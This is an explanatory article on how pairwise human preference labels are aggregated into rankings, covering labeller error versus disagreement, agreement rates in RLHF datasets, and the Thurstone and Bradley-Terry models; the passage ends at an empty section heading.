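# How labeller disagreement and error in pairwise human labels distort rankings, and which noise models handle them

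## How do pairwise labels become a ranking, and in what ways can a label mislead?

Pairwise comparison is a method for measuring things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of an essay or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. People see two items at a time and say which is better, and a researcher combines their answers into a ranking. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a statistical basis in 1927. Examiners now use it to mark essays, and AI developers use it to compare and train models. One person's answer about one pair is a pairwise label, and the person who gives it is a labeller (also called an annotator, rater or judge). Labels often conflict. Some conflicts come from mistakes and others from people wanting different things, and the two kinds look the same in the raw data.

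### From labels to a ranking

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain Schrödinger's cat, and the developer has four candidate responses. A is long and accurate, B is short and accurate, C is long and contains a factual mistake, and D is long and goes off topic. Ten labellers each compare all six pairs, which makes 60 labels. Each cell of this invented table gives the share of labellers who preferred the row's response to the column's.

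| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.17 |

Each share estimates a win probability, P(i beats j), which is the chance that a randomly drawn label on the pair i, j favours i. The two cells for a pair always add up to one. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mao, 2018) uses the same general setup, with a matrix of unknown win probabilities and each label treated as a coin toss weighted by the matching probability. If labellers at large were evenly divided between A and B, a sample of ten labels would still split 6–4 or wider about three times in four, so the table is weak evidence that B really beats A.

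The simplest way to get a ranking is to average each row, which gives an item's Borda score, its average win probability against the other items. A's score is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70, and sorting by score gives the order A, B, C, D. The Copeland rule instead counts how many opponents each item beats by majority, and it puts B first because B beats all three others. The two rules rank the same labels differently because A beats C and D by wide margins, which raises its Borda score, while B beats everyone narrowly. Another method is to fit a parametric model, which gives each item a score and assumes that score differences determine the win probabilities.

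### Why ask for comparisons instead of grades?

A grade out of ten can carry more information than a comparison, because it has ten possible values rather than two, and sorting grades turns them into comparisons. But direct comparisons can be more accurate. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned people to give numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. The converted numbers had the higher error rate on all seven tasks. The error rates were 46% against 17% for distances between cities, but only 31% against 29% for advertising taglines. Comparing was also faster on every task. People evidently do not compare two things by grading each in their heads and subtracting. Because a single comparison carries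 little information, Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give the better final estimate only where their error is low enough.

Grades also need a common scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) points out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. Saying "this one is better" needs no such calibration. Grades can also be too coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), labellers graded two AI responses from 1 to 5 and then compared them. They still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades. But comparisons are purely relative, so they cannot show that every response is bad. They also waste effort early on, when many pairs are of no interest, which is why Goldberger and Rudi begin with ratings and switch to comparisons once the strong candidates have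 emerged.

A recent test with experts supports this. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal work from an AI model instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. A single comparison favoured the work intended to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores on a checklist of criteria. When the researchers pooled the comparisons within each task, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation), against 0.150 for the checklist scores. So labels that are individually not much better than a coin toss can produce a good ranking, as long as their mistakes tend to cancel out.

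### Why labels rarely fit one order

In the example, the order B, A, C, D agrees with 45 of the 60 labels, and no other order agrees with more. The majority preferences there all fit a single order, but in other data they can form a cycle, in which each item beats the next by majority and the last beats the first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic case from voting theory. A third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with a two-thirds majority. Nobody has made a mistake or contradicted themselves, so a cycle in the data does not prove that the labelling was careless, although careless labelling can also produce one.

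No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since the item with the highest score would have to lose to one with a lower score. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if there are no ties or cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority. When they randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible orders of three responses, about 6% of draws gave a cycle. In their random models of rankings, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Real labellers have more in common than randomly drawn rankings do, so these figures don't predict how often cycles occur in a real dataset.

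A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item by majority, as B does in the table above. There can be at most one, and there may be none, as in the three-way ring. A Condorcet winner can also exist when the items below it form a cycle, as in an example Liu and colleagues construct with four responses, where one beats the other three with 53%, 52% and 51% of the labels.

### Error, disagreement and the kinds of misleading label

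An error is a label that differs from the one the same labeller would give after careful thought, or that contradicts a fact that settles the question. Disagreement means that people label the same pair differently, whether through error or because they apply different standards. Disagreement is visible in the data, but error usually isn't. Either can occur without the other. If ten labellers all overlook the mistake in C, for example, they agree perfectly and are wrong. In practice the two are easy to confuse. Two of the seven tasks that Shah and colleagues ran had no correct answer, yet they counted conflicting answers to those tasks as error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by having labellers explain each label and later judge whether the explanations were valid. They counted labels without a valid explanation as errors, but not differing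 labels that each had one.

The simplest error is a random slip. For example, the one labeller who preferred the rambling D to A may have clicked the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) puts lapses of attention and confusion over unclear guidelines in this class.

Near-ties are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues gave their labellers no way to call two acceptable responses equal, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. On 22% of the pairs, the labellers split and their average preference rounded to zero. A labeller who finds two responses equally good but has to choose one will pick at random. Neither choice is wrong, so the label is not an error, though it will produce disagreement. It becomes an error only if a closer look would have revealed a difference.

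Labellers who lack the skill to assess a pair can make errors that they take for sound judgements. The two labellers who preferred C to A perhaps did not know enough physics to spot the mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large set of preference labels, compared several labelling methods against a trusted set of labels. People working without AI tools matched the trusted set on 81% of objective pairs, and people working with AI models matched it on 87%. On subjective pairs the difference was one percentage point. Unskilled labellers also rely on surface cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rewarded dense answers with many references and missed factual errors in them.

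Some features, such as a response's position on the screen, pull many labels in the same direction. Wang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%, but stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language labels, found that people had no significant preference for either position. Any effect of position is an error, because display order doesn't make a response better.

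Length is harder to interpret. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker legal work to reverse which text in each pair was longer, then had lawyers compare the pairs again. Assuming that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, about 66% of the better work's original above-chance advantage was associated with length. The experiment cannot show whether this reflects a bias or whether good legal work is longer because it covers more, which would make length a fair sign of quality.

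Labellers can disagree because their values differ, without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects pairs of AI responses on which labellers disagreed. One prompt was a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. The AI refused in one response and helped enthusiastically in the other. Labellers who disagree about that pair may each keep their answer however long they reflect.

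Labellers who share values can still apply different criteria. Another prompt in the same collection told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one response the chatbot described itself in the role, and in the other it imitated the command line. Both are fair readings of the prompt. In the invented example, the four labellers who preferred A to B may have judged by thoroughness and the other six by brevity. Such a split is disagreement, but if the instructions named a criterion, a labeller who used a different one made an error. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the splits they studied to taste and ambiguity rather than mistakes. They base this on their own reading of the pairs, and their readers agreed only moderately about the causes.

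### What happens when the question is repeated

If a labeller gets a pair wrong one time in five, independently each time, the majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1%. Repeating the question reduces this kind of error, but not errors that recur whenever the same pair is shown. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which asking again always returns the same answer. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order, and the best it can do is place items near their true positions.

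If the same person labels a pair twice, their personal taste affects both labels. A different person may have different tastes, but adding more labellers doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

| Kind of label | Error or disagreement? | Same labeller again | More labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Error | Averages out | Averages out |
| Near-tie | Disagreement; error if a closer look would settle it | Tends to an even split | Tends to an even split |
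| Low skill | Error | Recurs | Recurs if they lack the same knowledge |
| Pull of position | Error | Cancels if the items swap places | Recurs unless the items swap places |
| Pull of length | Either | Recurs | Recurs |
| Different values | Disagreement | Recurs | Shows how opinion divides |
| Different criteria | Disagreement; error if the instructions set the criterion | Recurs unless the labeller switches criterion | Shows how criteria divide |

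### Which pairs people compare

A ranking can be wrong even when every label is sound. The example used a balanced design, in which every pair is compared equally often, here ten times. Balance requires many more labels as the number of items grows, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four responses and 4,950 for a hundred. Large projects therefore tend to label only some pairs, and an uneven selection makes the design unbalanced.

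Suppose the win probabilities in the table stay the same, but A is compared with B 30 times and C with D 30 times, with ten labels on each of the other four pairs. The expected share of wins becomes 0.66 for C, 0.62 for B, 0.58 for A and 0.14 for D. A and C have swapped places, with B still second, because most of C's comparisons are now against D, an easy opponent, while most of A's are against B, its hardest. Each response still takes part in 50 comparisons, so equal numbers of comparisons are not enough to prevent this distortion. (Usage varies, and *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) applies "balanced" to equal numbers alone and calls the stricter design "round-robin".) A model that allows for the strength of each opponent can correct the distortion if the model is right.

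### From labels to a trained AI system

AI developers also use pairwise labels for training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes. Labellers compare pairs of responses to many different prompts. The developers use these labels to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score, which tends to be higher for the response people preferred. The AI system then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. If the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can change the system's behaviour a great deal. The labels cover only a sparse sample of the possible responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate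 to the rest. The standard version also treats labellers as interchangeable, so it counts a slip, a preference for longer responses and a considered moral view as the same sort of evidence.

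## How often do human labellers disagree, and does it change the ranking?

Researchers can count errors directly when a question has a right answer. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) reports error rates for three of the seven Mechanical Turk tasks from the earlier study by Shah and colleagues. The rates were 17% for distances between cities, 20% for the pitch of piano notes (265 comparisons) and 40% for spelling mistakes (184 comparisons). Guessing would be wrong half the time, so a single label from the spelling task carried little information.

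Most essays and AI responses have no answer key, so instead of error rates, researchers usually report agreement rates, meaning how often two people who label the same pair choose the same item. If each person errs independently with probability e on every pair, two people agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², because they are either both right or both wrong. Error rates of 17%, 20% and 40% therefore give agreement rates of 72%, 68% and 52%. An agreement rate alone can't distinguish error from differences in taste. A rate of 72% could come from labellers who are right five times out of six, or from labellers who never make a mistake but all agree on only 44% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest as a matter of taste.

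### Agreement about AI responses

The early figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 73%. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the pairs. Discussion can reveal details people missed, in which case much of the original disagreement was error, but it can also lead people to defer to a colleague. On one hard pair, seven labellers split 4–3, with the majority choosing a summary that misreported what the writer had said over one that was accurate but missed the point of the post.

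OpenAI's next project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covered a much wider range of requests. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63%, but this is agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers, on about 320 examples. The researchers suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

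Recent projects often use specialists and harder material. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work from their own occupations, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Labellers for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared responses from AI agents that handle personal information, and those for *DramaGrow* (2026) compared AI-written drama series. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a study in which people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

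| Source | What people compared | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyAlign* | Responses involving private information | 78.1% |
| *DramaGrow* | Drama series | About 77%, calculated from the vote counts |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 71.4% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | 56.0% |

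Most of these rates are close to those of 2020 and 2022, so labellers still disagree even when they are experts and have an hour to think. Agreement depends more on the subject. For the research reports, agreement beyond chance (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts.

Raw percentages can also overstate how well labellers agree when one answer is much more common than the other. In *PrivacyAlign*, labellers also marked whether each response left out something important. They agreed 75.8% of the time, but they marked only 16.5% of responses, and two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

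An AI model that predicts preferences can match human labels more often than the labellers match each other. If labellers err 17% of the time, a model that always picks the better item matches 83% of their labels, while two labellers agree only 72% of the time. In the persuasion study, an AI judge matched the majority of human labellers 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed 56.0% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore not a ceiling for such models, though researchers sometimes treat it as one, as they did with the 71.4% in the research-report data.

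An average also doesn't show how disagreement is spread over the pairs. In *DramaGrow*, all five labellers gave the same answer on 54 of the 96 pairs, four agreed on 20, and three agreed on 21. The last pair split 2–2–1, since labellers could also answer "hard to distinguish". If every label had the same chance of being wrong, 77% agreement would imply about 47 unanimous pairs, 36 with one dissenter and 13 split 3–2. There were fewer lone dissenters and more near-even splits than that, so the disagreement is concentrated on particular pairs.

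### Why labellers diverge

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Labellers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. A pair counts if any of its three to five labellers disagreed, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement rates above. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeller strongly preferred the first response and at least one strongly preferred the second.

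The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes from a list of ten. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
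| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Only the row on mistakes in a response suggests labeller error, and even those disagreements may come from two people who notice the same mistake but differ over how much it matters. But this method probably understates error, because almost any two responses differ in length or format, and a reader who looks for a reason behind a disagreement will usually find one. For example, if a tired labeller clicks at random on a pair of unequal length, the result looks like a disagreement about length.

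### Asking the same person twice

Few studies of AI preference data ask the same person about the same pair twice, and the clearest recent one is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

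The labellers preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few cases that difference could be chance. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all of the remaining 32% were reversals.

These people were best placed to say which answer they wanted, yet they agreed with themselves about as often as different labellers agree with each other in the table above. A person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would make the same choice on two occasions 68% of the time. The tasks differ too much to subtract one rate from the other, but the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between labellers comes from each labeller's own inconsistency.

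### Labels without a settled preference

A labeller who answers inconsistently may have a real preference and sometimes fail to report it, or may have no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that having no preference is common in the data used to train AI. They draw on 1960s survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People had no opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

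The paper separates non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Constructed preferences carry some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the paper accepts that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. It suggests discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight.

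The researchers used scores on a 100-point scale, not pairwise labels. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases (19.9%). In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the response and the AI model were exactly the same. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the rating process, such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

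These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in pairwise data. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the cases chosen because their scores conflicted, not 57% of all ratings. Someone who uses the scale differently over time might still choose consistently between two responses shown together. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content people can have a preference about.

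A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Leaving out the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency pulls verdicts in one direction instead of averaging out. The gap could also arise because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent, since two such scores cannot differ by much. In that case, leaving out inconsistent labellers might remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

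Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, according to the paper, because they persist among labellers who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items. The paper also argues against using one richer statistical model to absorb the inconsistency, because this would blur cases that need different remedies. A developer should discard a label if the person had no real opinion (a "non-attitude"), but rewrite the instructions if people misunderstood the task. Consistency checks also miss differences in criteria, because a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all.

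One experiment gives some support to the idea that people hold many of their pairwise choices weakly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI-written texts, and four times each, the experimenters presented the text a person had rejected as the one they had chosen. Of the 50 people, 39 reported none of the swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 swaps went unreported. Some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Others defended the swapped text with reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they retained some trace of it. People can also forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose even if they had a good reason for choosing it.

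### Estimates of how much of a dataset is noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, are noisy. The estimate is 47.77% for SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, but only 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

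They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier trained on other parts of the data confidently predicts a different one. This method cannot separate error from disagreement, because it flags careless clicks along with considered minority opinions and close calls that went the less predictable way. It also misses errors that most labellers share, because the classifier learns those errors too. If people consistently reward confident falsehoods, for example, the flagged labels will tend to be those of the few who checked the facts.

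A more basic cause of the high figure for HH-RLHF may be that the classifier had to predict whether each response had won without seeing the one it was compared with. Pan and colleagues train models that score one response at a time, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF. Anthropic's paper describes about 162,000 comparisons, so each comparison appears to have been split into two samples. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled, as would a poor one that beat something worse. With equal numbers of winners and losers, random predictions would contradict half of the labels, which is not far from the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP. The three datasets with low estimates all supply scores or severity levels for single responses, which suit this method far better. The 38.97% is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic's labellers were wrong that often.

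*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that every pair has one hidden true preference, and estimates each labeller's reliability by how well their labels match it.

### Would other labellers produce a different ranking?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested whether a ranking of AI models depends on who supplies the labels. Its main data were the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, which cover six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison, and ties were allowed. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the comparisons, including cases where one chose a tie and the other picked a winner.

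Each pool has only two labellers, so a split leaves no majority. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different answers on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a smaller comparison, the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

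Ordinary error could account for the whole 9.2%, so this does not yet show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all labellers are alike, and each independently picks the better response 80% of the time. Two of them will both pick the better response 64% of the time and both pick the worse one 4% of the time. Leaving ties aside, when two such pairs are each unanimous, they will name opposite winners in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68², or 11%, of cases.

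Jha's tests of AI judges are better evidence of a real difference between crowd and expert labels. On items where the judges' verdicts did not depend on the order of the responses, all three judges matched the crowd's majority label more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Labellers also differ in ways other than expertise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences in pairwise preferences between demographic groups, and the leaderboard in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adjusts each model's score for the labeller's age, ethnicity and politics.

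Despite this disagreement, the experts' labels and the crowd's labels put the six models in the same order. This also happened with the six models in MT-Bench. Many of the differences on single items cancelled out in the averages.

The result held under most but not all ways of resolving disagreements. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means that when two labellers in a pool disagree, the pool's label is whichever of their answers comes first in that list.

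| Rule for a pool's label | Opposite winners | Models that changed place |
|---|---|---|
| Use only items where both pools are unanimous | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Jha attributes the exception to this dataset's label imbalance, with B labels outnumbering A labels by 1.78 to 1, and notes that the mirror-image rule changes nothing. Even so, the share of items with opposite winners varies twelvefold depending on a choice that many papers would not mention.

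The ranking may also have stayed the same because the models' win rates were far enough apart. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed those win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two adjacent models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping.

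To model larger leaderboards, Jha spreads more models evenly over the same range of win rates. With ten models, neighbours are about 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair has roughly a 19.5% chance of swapping. If the nine pairs are independent, the chance that none swaps is 0.805⁹, or about 0.14, so the chance of at least one swap is 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.28 for six models and 0.9997 for twenty.

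The calculation assumes that the shifts follow a normal distribution and are independent across models, and only six models are available to check this. Jha also resampled the real items and found that the order changed 28% of the time. This matches the calculated 0.28, which Jha treats as a reason to trust the larger figures, but the match is weak support for the exact figures. The calculated 0.28 is for six evenly spaced models, while the real ones were unevenly spaced. One pair of them had a 38% chance of changing order, and the whole leaderboard can't be less likely to change than that pair. Applying the formula to the real gaps gives about 60%. Resampling also varies the items while keeping the same labellers, whereas the formula treats each model's shift as a fresh random draw.

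The general point is more secure, because neighbouring models get closer together as more are added to a leaderboard. By the same formula, six or seven of the nineteen neighbouring pairs on a twenty-model leaderboard would swap, though a swap between near-equals may matter little to a reader. It is less clear how much of this instability comes from who the labellers are. Two groups of crowdworkers would also produce somewhat different win rates by chance, and Jha does not measure how different. More labels would reduce the chance difference, but not any real difference between experts and crowdworkers.

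## What do the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models assume about error?

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models are the best-known parametric models. Each turns the difference between two items' scores into a win probability using a fixed curve called the link function. In both, conflicting labels come from random variation around the scores, and the models differ only in the shape of that variation.

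### Thurstone's law

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the observation that people answer the same question differently on different occasions. He assumed that each item evokes a value in the person looking at it, that this value varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the item with the larger value at that moment. The values for item i follow a normal distribution with mean sᵢ, which is the item's score, and standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how ambiguous the item is. An essay that seems brilliant one day and muddled the next has a large standard deviation.

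The difference between the two values in a comparison is also normal. Its mean is sᵢ − sⱼ and its variance is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ, where r is the correlation between the two values. Item i wins whenever the difference is positive, so

P(i beats j) = Φ[(sᵢ − sⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. A generous mood raises both values at once, which makes r positive and largely cancels out in the comparison. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a fine essay can make the one beside it look worse.

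If every pair had its own correlation, the unknowns would always outnumber the observed win rates. Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which add a simplifying assumption.

| Case | Who judges | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person, each pair many times | r is the same for all pairs |
| II | Many people, each pair once | Also, values are normally distributed across the group |
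| III | Either | r is zero |
| IV | Either | r is zero and the spreads are similar |
| V | Either | r is zero and the spreads are equal |

In Case V the formula simplifies to Φ[(sᵢ − sⱼ) / (σ√2)]. For example, if 80% of labels favour i, the two scores are 1.19σ apart. "The Thurstone model" usually means this version, although Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

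Thurstone's Case I applies his equation to one person judging repeatedly, so the spread measures that person's inconsistency. Case II applies the same equation to many people judging once each, so the spread also includes the differences between them. Suppose people see one essay as 2 points better than another on average. Their settled views of the gap vary with a standard deviation of 3, and each person's judgement varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the better essay wins Φ(2/5) ≈ 66% of the labels. The result would be the same if everyone held the same settled view but each person's judgement varied with a standard deviation of 5. The model therefore combines error and disagreement into a single quantity, and separating them requires information about who gave which label.

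Thurstone thought it was safe to assume a normal distribution for a group unless prejudice for or against some feature split it. He tested this in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), where 239 students with deliberately varied backgrounds chose which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with. Across 210 pairs, the Case V predictions missed the observed shares by 3 percentage points on average. When he repeated 21 of the pairs, the observed shares changed by about 2 points. The error was largest for Jews, at 6 points. Because 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the others, Thurstone suspected that opinion of Jews had two peaks or an unusually wide spread. Overall, a model with one score per item still fitted a divided group well, so a good fit is not evidence that labellers agree.

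### Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength π and sets

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who was rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

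One way to derive the Bradley-Terry model is to require that odds multiply along a chain. If i beats j at odds of 2 to 1 and j beats k at 3 to 1, then i must beat k at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This rule holds for every set of three items only if each item has a strength π and the odds that i beats j equal πᵢ/πⱼ. With scores λ = ln π, the log-odds are λᵢ − λⱼ, so the probability that i beats j is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)).

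The model also follows from Thurstone's picture of varying values if the variation has a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided with a long upper tail, instead of a normal one. The chance that item j's value falls below x is then exp(−πⱼe^−x). To find the chance that i wins, multiply this by the probability density of i's value at x, which is πᵢe^−x exp(−πᵢe^−x), and add up over all x. Substituting u = e^−x gives

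P(i beats j) = ∫₀^∞ πᵢ exp(−(πᵢ + πⱼ)u) du = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Hamilton and colleagues interpret the two distributions psychologically. A person's impression of an item will be roughly normal if it is the average of many small signals, which leads to Thurstone's model, and often roughly Gumbel if it is the strongest of many signals, which leads to Bradley-Terry. Nobody observes these signals directly, so people usually choose between the models for convenience.

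### Fitting the scores

Suppose labellers compare three essays, E, F and G, 15 times per pair. E beats F 9–6, E beats G 13–2, and F beats G 9–6, so E has 22 wins, F has 15 and G has 8. The likelihood is the probability of these labels for a given set of strengths. It is a product with one factor for each label:

L = [πE/(πE + πF)]⁹ [πF/(πE + πF)]⁶ [πE/(πE + πG)]¹³ [πG/(πE + πG)]² [πF/(πF + πG)]⁹ [πG/(πF + πG)]⁶

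The usual fit chooses the strengths that make L as large as possible. At that point each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This gives a simple procedure. Start with all strengths equal to 1, then repeatedly replace each one with

new πᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times people compared i with j. In the first round E's strength becomes 22 / (15/2 + 15/2) = 1.47, while F's becomes 1 and G's 0.53. Only ratios matter, so the table rescales each round to make G's strength 1.

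| Round | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2.01 | 1 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The labels are about 100 times more probable under the final strengths than under equal ones. But the model predicts that E beats F 67% of the time and G 80% of the time, while the observed rates are 60% and 87%. The strengths depend only on each item's total wins and the number of comparisons per pair. In a balanced design like this one, they always rank the items by total wins.

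The procedure can also fail to produce finite scores. An item that has won every comparison gets an infinite score, because raising its strength always makes the labels more probable. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which is that however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. When this condition isn't met, adjustments such as a penalty on extreme values can keep the scores finite, as Cattelan (2012) describes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

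### Why the two curves nearly agree

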